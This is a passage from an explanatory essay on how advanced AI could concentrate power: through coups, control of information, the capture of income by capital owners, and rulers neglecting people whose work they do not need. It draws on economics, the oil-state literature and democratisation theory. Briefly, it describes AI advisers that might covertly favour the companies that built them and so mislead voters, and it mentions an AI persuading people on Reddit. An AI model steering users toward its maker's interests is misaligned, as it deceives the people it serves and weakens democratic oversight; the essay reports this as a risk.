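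A small group could also take power by controlling what people know. Hadshar worries that AI companies and governments will hide what their systems can do, and that events will move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. As in her Apex AI story, people may come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, either because someone trained the advisers to do so or because nobody checked. Voters might then not notice that they were losing power, even if they would have objected.

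Limited evidence suggests that AI can be persuasive. Davidson and Filan discussed an experiment that they believed University of Zurich researchers had run, in which AI posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. As Davidson remembers it, the AI ranked in or near the top 1% for persuasiveness. But winning over a stranger in one exchange is much easier than keeping a whole country misinformed for years. Davidson expected AI to become good at long-term political strategy later, because political plans give much less clear feedback to train on than coding does.

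Turkey's failed coup shows how hard it is to silence every source of news in a modern country. That protection weakens if people get most of their news through a few companies' AI models. But competition between companies might give everyone a capable AI adviser, which could help voters catch officials and executives who mislead them. Hadshar calls this route the least studied and doubts that it could concentrate power on its own.

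Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. That is a fair demand, since voters can tax a rich company or break it up. Control of information matters because it could keep voters from seeing any need to do so.

### What stands in the way

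Armed forces are cautious about new weapons. They test what they buy and worry about foreign spies, but commanders also fear falling behind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI will decide to replace the humans. It also asks whether such weapons could leave any room for the kind of disobedience humans are capable of. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that even wars between smaller powers make speed and autonomy look more valuable, although rules that keep a human in the loop could preserve the ability to override the machines. Caution is therefore likely to be weakest in a crisis, which is also when a leader could most easily demand personal control.

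Rivals would have AI too, and might use it to expose or resist a plot. Davidson told AXRP that this helps less against a head of state than one might expect, because opponents could have excellent AI and still have no way to install it on government-owned robots. Rivals are a bigger obstacle for companies. Davidson knows of no case in which arms manufacturers used their own weapons to stage a coup, because they would need soldiers to fight for them and several competing suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, but several suppliers would still have to conspire unless one or two AI projects came to supply nearly everything.

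A government could also notice that a company was growing too strong. Factories, data centres and trillions of dollars in revenue are hard to hide, and a government with a loyal army can send in troops. A private robot army therefore seems unlikely while the government is still stronger than the company. This is less reassuring if the government already depends on the company for weapons and tax revenue. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the chief executive strikes because the government tries to break up the company.

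Hadshar concedes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post imagined cynical leaders responding to the threat of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI labs.

Finally, someone who seizes a state still has to run it. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one, because the country could not function without the rest of society's cooperation. He argues that AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. But replacing a tenth of an army is a much smaller task than replacing the workers who keep the electricity on and the hospitals open. If a coup came before AI could do most of that work, the new rulers would still face strikes and would have to stay in power until AI could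 do it.

### After Claude Mythos

In April 2025, Forethought described hacking as a path to power only for AI far more capable than any that existed. A year later, Anthropic, a leading AI company, had built Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own. Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first.

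Mythos made the hacking path more credible, as well as a more modest version in which a few people with such a model might disrupt vital computer systems at a decisive moment in a political crisis, without taking control of any robots. That would require fewer accomplices and less technical skill than before.

Glasswing shifted attention to who decides which organisations can protect themselves. Helping defenders first is a sensible response to the danger, but it left that choice to a private company, with no agreed public rules for making it. Anyone planning a coup would have a strong reason to pressure or infiltrate such a company.

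No company is likely to keep the best cyber abilities to itself for long, because AI developers tend to catch up with one another quickly, and models that anyone can download will probably follow, though a plotter might need an advantage for only a few days. Wider access would also give more small groups the means to cause disruption. But hackers could seize power in the way Forethought describes only if the army had already handed much of its fighting to machines.

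## Who would receive the income if AI did most of the work?

The value-capture argument is that whoever controls superintelligence gains power through wealth, because they take most of what it produces and so decide how the world uses its resources. This can happen only if income moves from workers to owners and there are few owners.

### Labour, capital and how easily one replaces the other

People earn income either by working or by owning something. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners as profit, interest or rent.

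AI's effect on this split depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. When the elasticity is below 1, accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrate this with hammers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each earns less and hands earn more. When the elasticity is above 1, extra machines stay useful without extra hands, and capital's share grows.

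A standard formula puts numbers on this:

Y = [0.4K^r + 0.6L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r), so r = 1/3 gives an elasticity of 1.5. When K and L are both 1, output is 1 and workers in a competitive market receive 0.6 of it. If capital grows to 100 while labour stays at 1, the cube root of capital is about 4.64. The bracket is then 0.4 × 4.64 + 0.6 = 2.457, and output is 2.457³, or about 14.8. Labour's share falls from 60% to 0.6/2.457, or about 24%, but the wage rises from 0.6 to 24% of 14.8, or about 3.6, which is six times what it was.

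| Elasticity | Capital | Output | Labour share | Wage | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 99% | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 14.8 | 24% | 3.62 | 11.2 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 783 | 6.5% | 51 | 732 |
| Infinite | 100 | 40.6 | 1.5% | 0.60 | 40 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, workers get much richer while their share of income falls sharply. Someone who cares only about living standards might welcome this, but if money buys influence, workers' share matters more than how much they earn, because they have to compete with owners who can now outspend them three to one.

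Most evidence suggests that the past economy was closer to the row with an elasticity of 0.5. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. They expect AI to change this, because labour would stop being a bottleneck once machines could do everything workers do. Past estimates can't show whether they are right, since no earlier machines could do all of that work.

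### A ceiling on wages

In the table's last row, AI is a perfect substitute for a worker, and a hundredfold increase in capital doesn't raise wages. Wages could also fall, as in Bostrom's multipolar world, because no wage can exceed the cost of running an equivalent AI. If the chips, electricity and return to investors come to $10 an hour, an accountant can earn at most $10 an hour. If that cost drops to $1, the accountant can earn at most $1, however good they are. AI would also make many other things cheaper, which would partly offset the lower wages, but housing needs land, which AI can't make more of.

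Some economists think the ceiling on human wages could stay high even if AI were better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith says that well-paid human work is possible however good AI gets, though he doesn't promise it. His argument is based on comparative advantage. If the chips that could do an accountant's job would earn $500 an hour designing drugs, nobody will use them for accounting, because the true cost of the AI accountant is $500 an hour.

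The comparative advantage argument works only while computing power is scarce. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* suggests it might stay scarce because chips need land, capital and electricity, and transistors can shrink only so far. The article estimates that transistor density could still improve about 140-fold. Even that would lower a wage ceiling of $30 an hour to 21 cents, if running costs fell in proportion and demand for chips didn't push them back up. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the more basic point that comparative advantage guarantees some valuable human work, but not what it pays, how many jobs there are or who gets the gains.

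### Who owns the capital today

American workers already receive an unusually small share of income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that their share was the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and the chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, peaks at 66.2% in late 1960. A different measure, pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

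Most of the decline in workers' share of US income can't be blamed on AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of it reflects weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco says in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) that the recent productivity gains predate AI.

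A falling labour share concentrates income only if few people own the capital. If everyone held an equal slice, the move from 60% to 24% would leave nobody behind, because each person would gain as an owner what they lost as a worker. Actual ownership is nowhere near equal. Trammell and Patel give these figures for American households' holdings of public company shares in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Portion of public shares |
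|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Suppose people owned the capital in the worked example in these proportions and everyone earned the same wage. As capital grew from 1 to 100, the poorest half's share of all income would fall from 30% to 13%, while the richest 1%'s share would rise from 22% to 41%. The poorest half's income would still be about six times as high as before. If the labour share then fell to zero, they would receive only 1% of all income.

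Even this falls short of rule by a few owners. One per cent of Americans is more than three million people, who don't act together and mostly have no say in how the companies they own use their AI. For a small group to rule, ownership would have to keep concentrating.

### Trammell and Patel on what happens next

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed labour and its accumulation pushed wages up. They think he would be right under full automation, because accumulating capital would no longer raise wages in this way.

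The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, typically their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Shares would gain far more from automation, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9.

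Inequality would probably keep rising once AI did most of the work, because the rich save more and can get into better investments. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. The most promising AI companies often stay private for years, during which ordinary savers can't invest in them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Today an entrepreneur who starts with nothing can still become richer than people who inherited fortunes, but that would no longer be possible once AI did the inventing and somebody already owned the AI. Eventually almost everything would belong to those among the richest people at the time of the transition who saved most and invested for the long run.

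Poor countries would also lose their best way of catching up, which is to import equipment and make their underused labour more productive. Natural resources wouldn't make up for much of this loss. They earn only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, those countries would probably not receive more than that for a long time. In slides for a 2026 talk, Korinek likewise calls the problem most severe for the global distribution of income.

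All of this assumes that property rights survive. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in a reply, *Dos Capital*, that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One commenter on the essay expected AIs to end up owning the capital.

### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case in which capital receives nearly all income. He accepts that capital's share would rise as machines became easier to substitute for workers, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But he argues that it would approach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grew forever. Capital keeps growing only while a new machine earns enough to cover its own loss of value plus the 3–5% a year that savers want in return for delaying spending.

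Rapid progress makes this harder because new chips make the previous year's obsolete. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, so investors would need a return of about 33%, no matter how much capital already existed.

In the formula above, with an elasticity of 1.5, the yearly return on an extra unit of capital starts at 40%, drops to 11% when capital reaches 100, and never goes below 6.4%. Investors who need a 33% return stop adding capital when the labour share has fallen only to 56%, while those who need 8% stop when it is about 11%. Investors who need less than 6.4% never stop. The formula holds technology constant, though, and AI that kept improving might raise returns as fast as it made old hardware worthless.

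Albrecht's criticism is fair when applied to the zero-labour economy, but it weakens the value-capture argument less, because that argument doesn't require workers to receive nothing. It would still hold if 80% of income went to capital and a few people owned that capital.

### Some people will still want a human

Another objection is that people will always pay for things because a human does them. A concert by a robot, for example, may not count as a concert. Trammell first makes the case for this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, a person's wellbeing is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K stands for machine-made goods and L for human services. Machines can contribute up to ten units of wellbeing and humans at most one. With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending is only 9% when K is 1. But each extra unit of machine-made goods adds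 less wellbeing than the one before, and labour's share rises to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Even if people have only a mild taste for human services, those services could eventually account for most spending.

Trammell still doubts that it will. Other things would also stay scarce, such as beaches and newly invented goods. Some spending has no natural limit. For example, a country in an arms race always wants more weapons than its rival. People also have limited time, so human performances would have to compete for it with the astonishing entertainment that machines could offer.

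Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income without reversing it, above all because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that everyone would eventually own enough horses and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero. Trammell also points out that a few star entertainers could keep labour's share up while typical wages shrank relative to the economy.

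One of Trammell's better analogies compares human company to Coca-Cola Original, which had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although nobody else can make it. But the two may not be much alike. As Trammell grants, people still watch human chess players long after computers surpassed them.

### Lower prices and scarce land

Competition could also prevent AI companies from keeping the value their systems produce. If several companies sell nearly identical AI, prices should fall towards the cost of running it, and users would get the rest of the value. Railways enriched the people who shipped goods on them far more than the people who built them, and Trammell and Patel expect that most of the profits from AI will likewise go to the owners of whatever complements it.

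This is a strong objection to the idea that a few AI developers will automatically collect the world's income. But it fails if one company pulls far ahead of its rivals, or if a company keeps its best systems to itself and uses them to compete in every other industry. Low prices also don't help everyone equally. A person with no wage and no capital can't buy much even when prices are low, and firms that own factories, land or data gain more from cheap AI than households do.

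If a shortage of land or energy limited production, AI's owners would also receive a smaller share of income, because they would have to pay more to landlords and energy companies. Trammell and Patel think that natural resources could stay cheap for a long time, but that their owners would presumably receive nearly all income eventually, if robot factories and solar panels filled the world. That might change who is rich without increasing the number of rich people.

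### The "permanent underclass"

Some people in the technology industry predict a "permanent underclass" of people who own little when AGI arrives and whose descendants can never catch up. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, objects that they treat ownership as the only factor. In his view, a worker keeps a comparative advantage as long as a person and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. It also takes time to fit AI into organisations, and robots have to catch up with software. Albrecht reaches a similar conclusion and points out that training and wage subsidies still work while labour earns something.

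Other economists also doubt the gloomier forecasts. Paul Krugman (2026) has become more sceptical of extreme scenarios in which owners of capital win and workers lose, although he increasingly worries about how AI will affect pay for many traditional skills. Barr suggested in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) that AI might make workers more productive and help those on low and middle incomes most.

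Krier's complaint is a good one for the next decade or two, roughly as long as he expects people and AI to keep working side by side. In those years, a nurse with no shares will probably do better than an investor who backed the wrong company. But wages depend on AI remaining an imperfect substitute for people, and as AI improves, ownership comes closer to being the only source of market income. If it becomes the only source, people who own no assets will depend on income funded by taxes.

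### Taxing what the machines earn

Modern governments raise much of their revenue from wages, so they could run short of money just when more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that the most a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. They recommend relying first on consumption taxes, since owners pay them whenever they spend. Governments could also tax rents, which are returns beyond those needed to make an investment worthwhile, without discouraging investment.

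Later, AI systems might use most resources for things other than human consumption, such as building more AI, and a sales tax would miss those uses. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the AI capital itself. They compare the problem to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year, since cutting too much leaves less to harvest later. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4% a year.

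Not everyone thinks governments should prepare for this now. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) advises against changing the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) treat a higher capital share as one of several scenarios and stress how uncertain the timing and size of any change are.

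Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, and want it to be global because owners can move their investments. If capital earns 5% a year, an owner who sends all new investment abroad will have twice as much there as at home after about a decade. At 100% a year, that would take less than a year. A country that refused to join the tax could attract so much capital that it outgrew the others and no longer had to fear their sanctions.

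Albrecht thinks that even a global tax would backfire. Savers who can't get the return they want will spend their money instead of investing it, so firms will have less equipment and workers will earn less. That is a serious problem as long as wages depend on capital. In the table's last row they don't, so the wage would stay at 0.60 even if there were fewer machines. In that case a tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel concede, but it would also pay for transfers to people who had no other income.

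Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution might even get easier if democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard, and because voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

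## Do rulers serve people whose work they do not need?

Taxes on AI could support people who have no job and no shares, but only if those in charge want to collect the money and pass it on. If governments pay for schools and hospitals mainly because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax, they may stop paying once AI earns the money instead. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this will happen unless people act to prevent it.

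They argue that states and companies now look after ordinary people for economic and political reasons, not out of goodwill. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can vote leaders out or threaten to overthrow them.

They expect states to get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and their suppliers once AI does the work. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so a sharp rise in that figure would be an early sign of this shift. A state funded this way would have no financial reason to pay for its citizens' education, though many parents may still want a human teacher for their children.

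Drago and Laine also cite the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron made it possible to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such pressures, but they think incentives prevail in the long run.

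The economic reason explains government spending on schools much better than spending on pensions, since a government spends more on an 85-year-old than it will get back. So a lot of what governments do for people must already depend on the political reason or on something Drago and Laine leave out. Whether governments would still look after people in an automated economy depends on whether those other reasons would survive.

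### What oil does to governments

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test, because they live on income, such as oil revenue, that takes little work from their citizens to produce. A government with oil can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in how it is spent. The government can also use oil money to buy support and fund a large police force.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first careful statistical test of this idea, on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a 0–10 democracy scale five years later, after allowing for its income, earlier score, Muslim share of the population and membership in the OECD group of rich industrial countries. Oil exports would lower the score of a state as dependent on them as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995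 by 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Food and other farm exports did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and earns the state little.

Oil did the most damage in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that finds an oil field worth $10 billion a year in exports. The country would lose 0.93 points within five years if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if its average income were $8,000.

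Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that Ross didn't measure. Comparing each country only with its own past removes the differences between countries that stay constant over time. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he made this comparison.

A decade later, that footnote had become the main dispute. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected records going back to 1800 and followed individual countries over time. They plotted resource income against democracy for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resources appeared to have harmed democracy in only eight. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also ran statistical tests on a larger group of countries and found no harm.

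Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the tests on the same data and found that both sides were partly right. They objected mainly to treating two centuries as a single period. Nobody produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced even $100 worth per person, in 2007 dollars. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

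The political effects appeared soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate for countries without it was more than twice as high. Andersen and Ross also objected to judging an oil state only against its own past. The oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world moved much further, so oil may still have held them back.

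That answers Haber and Menaldo well, though Ross was defending his own earlier result. He and Andersen also admit they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. The effect is modest, too. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among the affected countries after 1984, or perhaps 4.5% if it affects only dictatorships.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that there is a general curse. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed results. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil. Smith and Waldner think any curse is almost entirely limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect the data are biased, since the small Gulf principalities are in the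 sample only because they survived as separate states.

Oil income probably helps some existing dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys working democracies. If AI income had the same effects, it would do more to entrench China's government than to end elections in the United States.

Before nationalisation, oil did little for rulers because foreign companies took most of the profit. Today the income from AI also goes to companies. A government that took over its AI companies would resemble the oil states after the 1970s. If the companies stayed private and grew richer than the government, the oil studies would offer little guidance, because no oil company could have replaced the state's army and officials.

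### Norway, Oman and Guyana

Norway is the standard example of a country that got rich on oil and stayed democratic. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its national fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine take Norway as proof that good institutions can overcome rulers' incentives to neglect people whose work they do not need, but warn that few countries have them.

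Other research supports the idea that the order of events matters. The working paper *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares each of 12 countries affected by the peak in giant oil discoveries from the 1970s with a weighted mix of similar countries that made no such discovery. In most of the 12, democracy suffered in the long run, but countries already highly democratic were unaffected. Researchers at the University of Sussex and the University of Copenhagen followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that giant oil discoveries made leaders safer in office only where democracy was weak.

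Guyana is the newest case. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. After losing a confidence vote in 2018, the government put off the election for over a year. When it was held, someone altered the tallies in the president's favour, and he took five months to concede. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, nonetheless conclude from interviews and political data that oil was not to blame. Guyana has winner-takes-all politics, two parties divided by ethnicity and leaders with little commitment to democracy, and it had already been a dictatorship without any oil from 1968 until free elections returned in 1992. Much of the recent trouble also came before the oil money. Guyana is therefore good evidence that people blame oil too readily, but it is too early to tell what decades of oil income will do there.

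The AI companies' home countries matter most. The United States had elections and courts long before it had AI, which puts it closer to Norway than to Saudi Arabia, where oil has supplied about 75% of state revenue. But old institutions don't guarantee safety. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies escape breakdown once they begin to slide towards autocracy.

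Some dictators with oil also treat their people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same man had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. So a government that doesn't need its people's work may or may not protect their children's lives.

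Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, think fear explains why some rulers with oil share the money and others don't. They expect these rulers to keep most of it unless an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. Rulers then spend more on welfare because it can draw people away from the movement, and oil pays for it. Separatist rebels don't have this effect, since welfare rarely wins over people who want their own country. In a worldwide comparison, oil states that faced a threat to the central government had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that did not.

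This seriously weakens the simple claim that rulers neglect people whose work they don't need. But it is much less reassuring if AI also makes revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to do so, and add that a ruler who pays out of fear can stop when the fear passes. Eibl and Hertog in effect reply that welfare tends to last, because cutting it gives opponents a cause to rally around. But this protects people only while opponents can still cause trouble.

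### Why elites gave up their monopoly on the vote

Most countries that are now democratic once gave the vote only to a minority, usually men with property. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in countries such as Britain and France extended the vote to avoid revolution. Lord Grey, the prime minister who passed Britain's 1832 Reform Act, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

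Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich shared the vote, rather than just handing out money, because nobody would have trusted them to keep paying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revolution would gain the poor 3 a year, or 30 over ten years. The poor are well organised this year, so the rich offer them 10 not to revolt. But the rich will pay again only in years when the poor are able to revolt. If that is true of one year in ten, the poor can expect 10 now and about 9 over the other nine years. The total is 19, so they would do better to revolt. If they had the vote, they could tax the rich 4 every year, or 40 over ten years. The poor would accept that, and the rich would rather lose 40 than everything.

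If the poor could revolt every other year, the elite's handouts would be worth 10 to them now and about 45 later. The poor would be better off accepting this than revolting, so the elite could prevent a revolution without sharing the vote. A rare chance to revolt can therefore be more likely to lead to democracy than a frequent one, because it gives the poor a reason to demand something permanent.

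In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this theory on European voting reforms between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could frighten an elite, rather than by unrest at home, which a debate about reform may itself cause. Reforms were more likely after such events, as the theory predicts.

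Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy. He points out that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, though, because a general strike or an unarmed crowd that soldiers won't shoot at can also frighten a government.

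Another explanation is that rulers needed soldiers. Mass armies relied on ordinary men risking their lives, and political rights were a credible way to reward them. Von Knebel notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Wars also cost money, and people who paid new taxes demanded a say in government.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because lost wars also bring revolutions, as in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918. A reform passed in those years could have come from gratitude to soldiers or from fear of them. There are also exceptions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without sending them to war, while the Soviet Union conscripted millions of people and never gave them a free election. Conscription may have strengthened people's claim to the vote where they could already press it, but it clearly wasn't enough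 by itself.

Another explanation in von Knebel's review is that elites accept democracy when it threatens them less. If the gap between rich and poor is small, voters have less reason to demand heavy taxes, and if the rich can move their wealth abroad, governments have to tax them lightly. AI could make democracy more threatening to its owners by making them much richer than everyone else, so that they had far more to lose from an election.

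These explanations disagree about the past but mostly agree about AI. An automated army needs no conscripts and has no soldiers who might hesitate to fire on a crowd. But Von Knebel mentions that if autonomous weapons spread to ordinary people, governments might have to fear the public again. He admits that those weapons would also reach people whom nobody wants to have them.

All of this concerns how people won the vote. Citizens of today's democracies already have it, and an elite that wanted to take it away would have to do something illegal or at least conspicuous. This gives citizens an advantage, but only as long as someone can stop the elite from trying.

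### Whom does a leader have to keep happy?

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, assumes that a leader wants to stay in office and needs the support of a certain number of people to do so. The leader spends money on whatever pleases those people most. Private favours work best when there are only a few of them. Favours split among millions would be too small to matter, so a leader who needs that many supporters does better by providing something everybody can use.

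Suppose a leader can either give $100 million in cash to supporters or spend it on clinics worth $50 to each citizen.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cash for each | Value of the clinics to each | What the leader chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2 million | $50 | Cash |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | Cash |
| 5 million | $20 | $50 | Clinics |

The leader switches to clinics once the number of supporters passes two million, even though nobody in the example has become kinder. The theory also explains why a dictator's generals can live in luxury in a country without clean water.

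A dictator who replaced those generals with AI would move up the table, perhaps needing only the handful of people who maintain the systems. In a democracy, the law requires a president to win millions of votes, whether or not the voters have jobs. Automation would not change that number as long as someone enforced the result. But it would reduce the number of people whose help a president needs to ignore the result, which is the danger in an AI-enabled coup.

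AI might also create new insiders before it makes the old ones unnecessary. The political scientist José Kaire studies why many dictatorships became more repressive after freeing their economies. He argues that dictators with powerful insiders crack down on the opposition to reassure those insiders that newcomers won't displace them. Kaire writes in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that China's leadership is promoting AI firms that follow Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who run those firms owe their success to Xi, he will depend less on the established elite. Kaire doesn't know how far this will go. A leader who came to depend on a few AI executives would have to keep them happy instead.

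### People who already live without working

Every rich country supports large numbers of people who don't work. Pensions are among the biggest items in most of their budgets, and pensioners, children and many disabled people receive care each year that costs far more than they pay in tax. This would be hard to explain if rights depended only on usefulness.

Drago and Laine's economic explanation for why states look after people fits children most easily, because they will later work and pay taxes. Pensioners are the hardest group for it to explain, because they will probably never work again. But they vote, and in most democracies they vote more than the young do. For about half a century, American children have been more likely than the elderly to be poor by the official measure. On economic grounds we would expect the opposite, since children have decades of work ahead of them. The comparison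 is rough, because pensioners also paid into the system and feel they have earned what they get. Still, it suggests that votes can protect people who have no economic value to the state.

Many disabled people can and do work, but democracies also protect those who never will, including groups too small to decide an election. Families, churches and campaigners have fought for that protection, and many other voters think it is right. It hasn't always held. The Nazi regime judged disabled people useless, publicised what they cost the taxpayer, and murdered them in large numbers. Even then, it had to take some account of what their relatives and neighbours thought. Protests helped halt the central gassing programme in 1941, although the killing continued by other means.

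These groups all live among people who do work. A soldier has parents, a nurse may have a disabled son, and nearly every taxpayer expects to grow old. A government that abandoned the old would anger the workers it relies on. In a fully automated economy, there would be no such workers to anger. But people without jobs would then be the overwhelming majority of voters, so if elections still counted, they would be in a stronger position than today's pensioners, who have to persuade others to pay for them.

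### No oil state has run without people

Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Rulers of oil states have some reason to develop the rest of the economy because oil runs out, but AI doesn't. AI could also replace people in offices, factories and the army, while oil replaces only the taxes they pay.

That difference makes the oil evidence hard to apply. Even the narrowest oil dictatorship has had to share with somebody. In Equatorial Guinea, the security services are almost the only part of the state that works for ordinary people, and they are the part the president needs most. With an automated force, he might not need to pay for even their loyalty.

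The Shah of Iran had oil money and a large army, but he was overthrown in 1979. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he relied on oil wealth and had no alliance with any independent social class. Oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the exports that paid for his government, and the army eventually stopped defending him. The Shah could do without Iranians' taxes, but he still needed Iranians to pump the oil and serve in his army.

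## Is control of AI becoming more concentrated?

A ruler who replaced workers and soldiers with AI would need chips, data centres and better models than other people have, so it matters how many others have similar resources. Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated since 2024. The best models are still close in capability, and models that anyone can download are a few months behind them.

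### Chips and data centres

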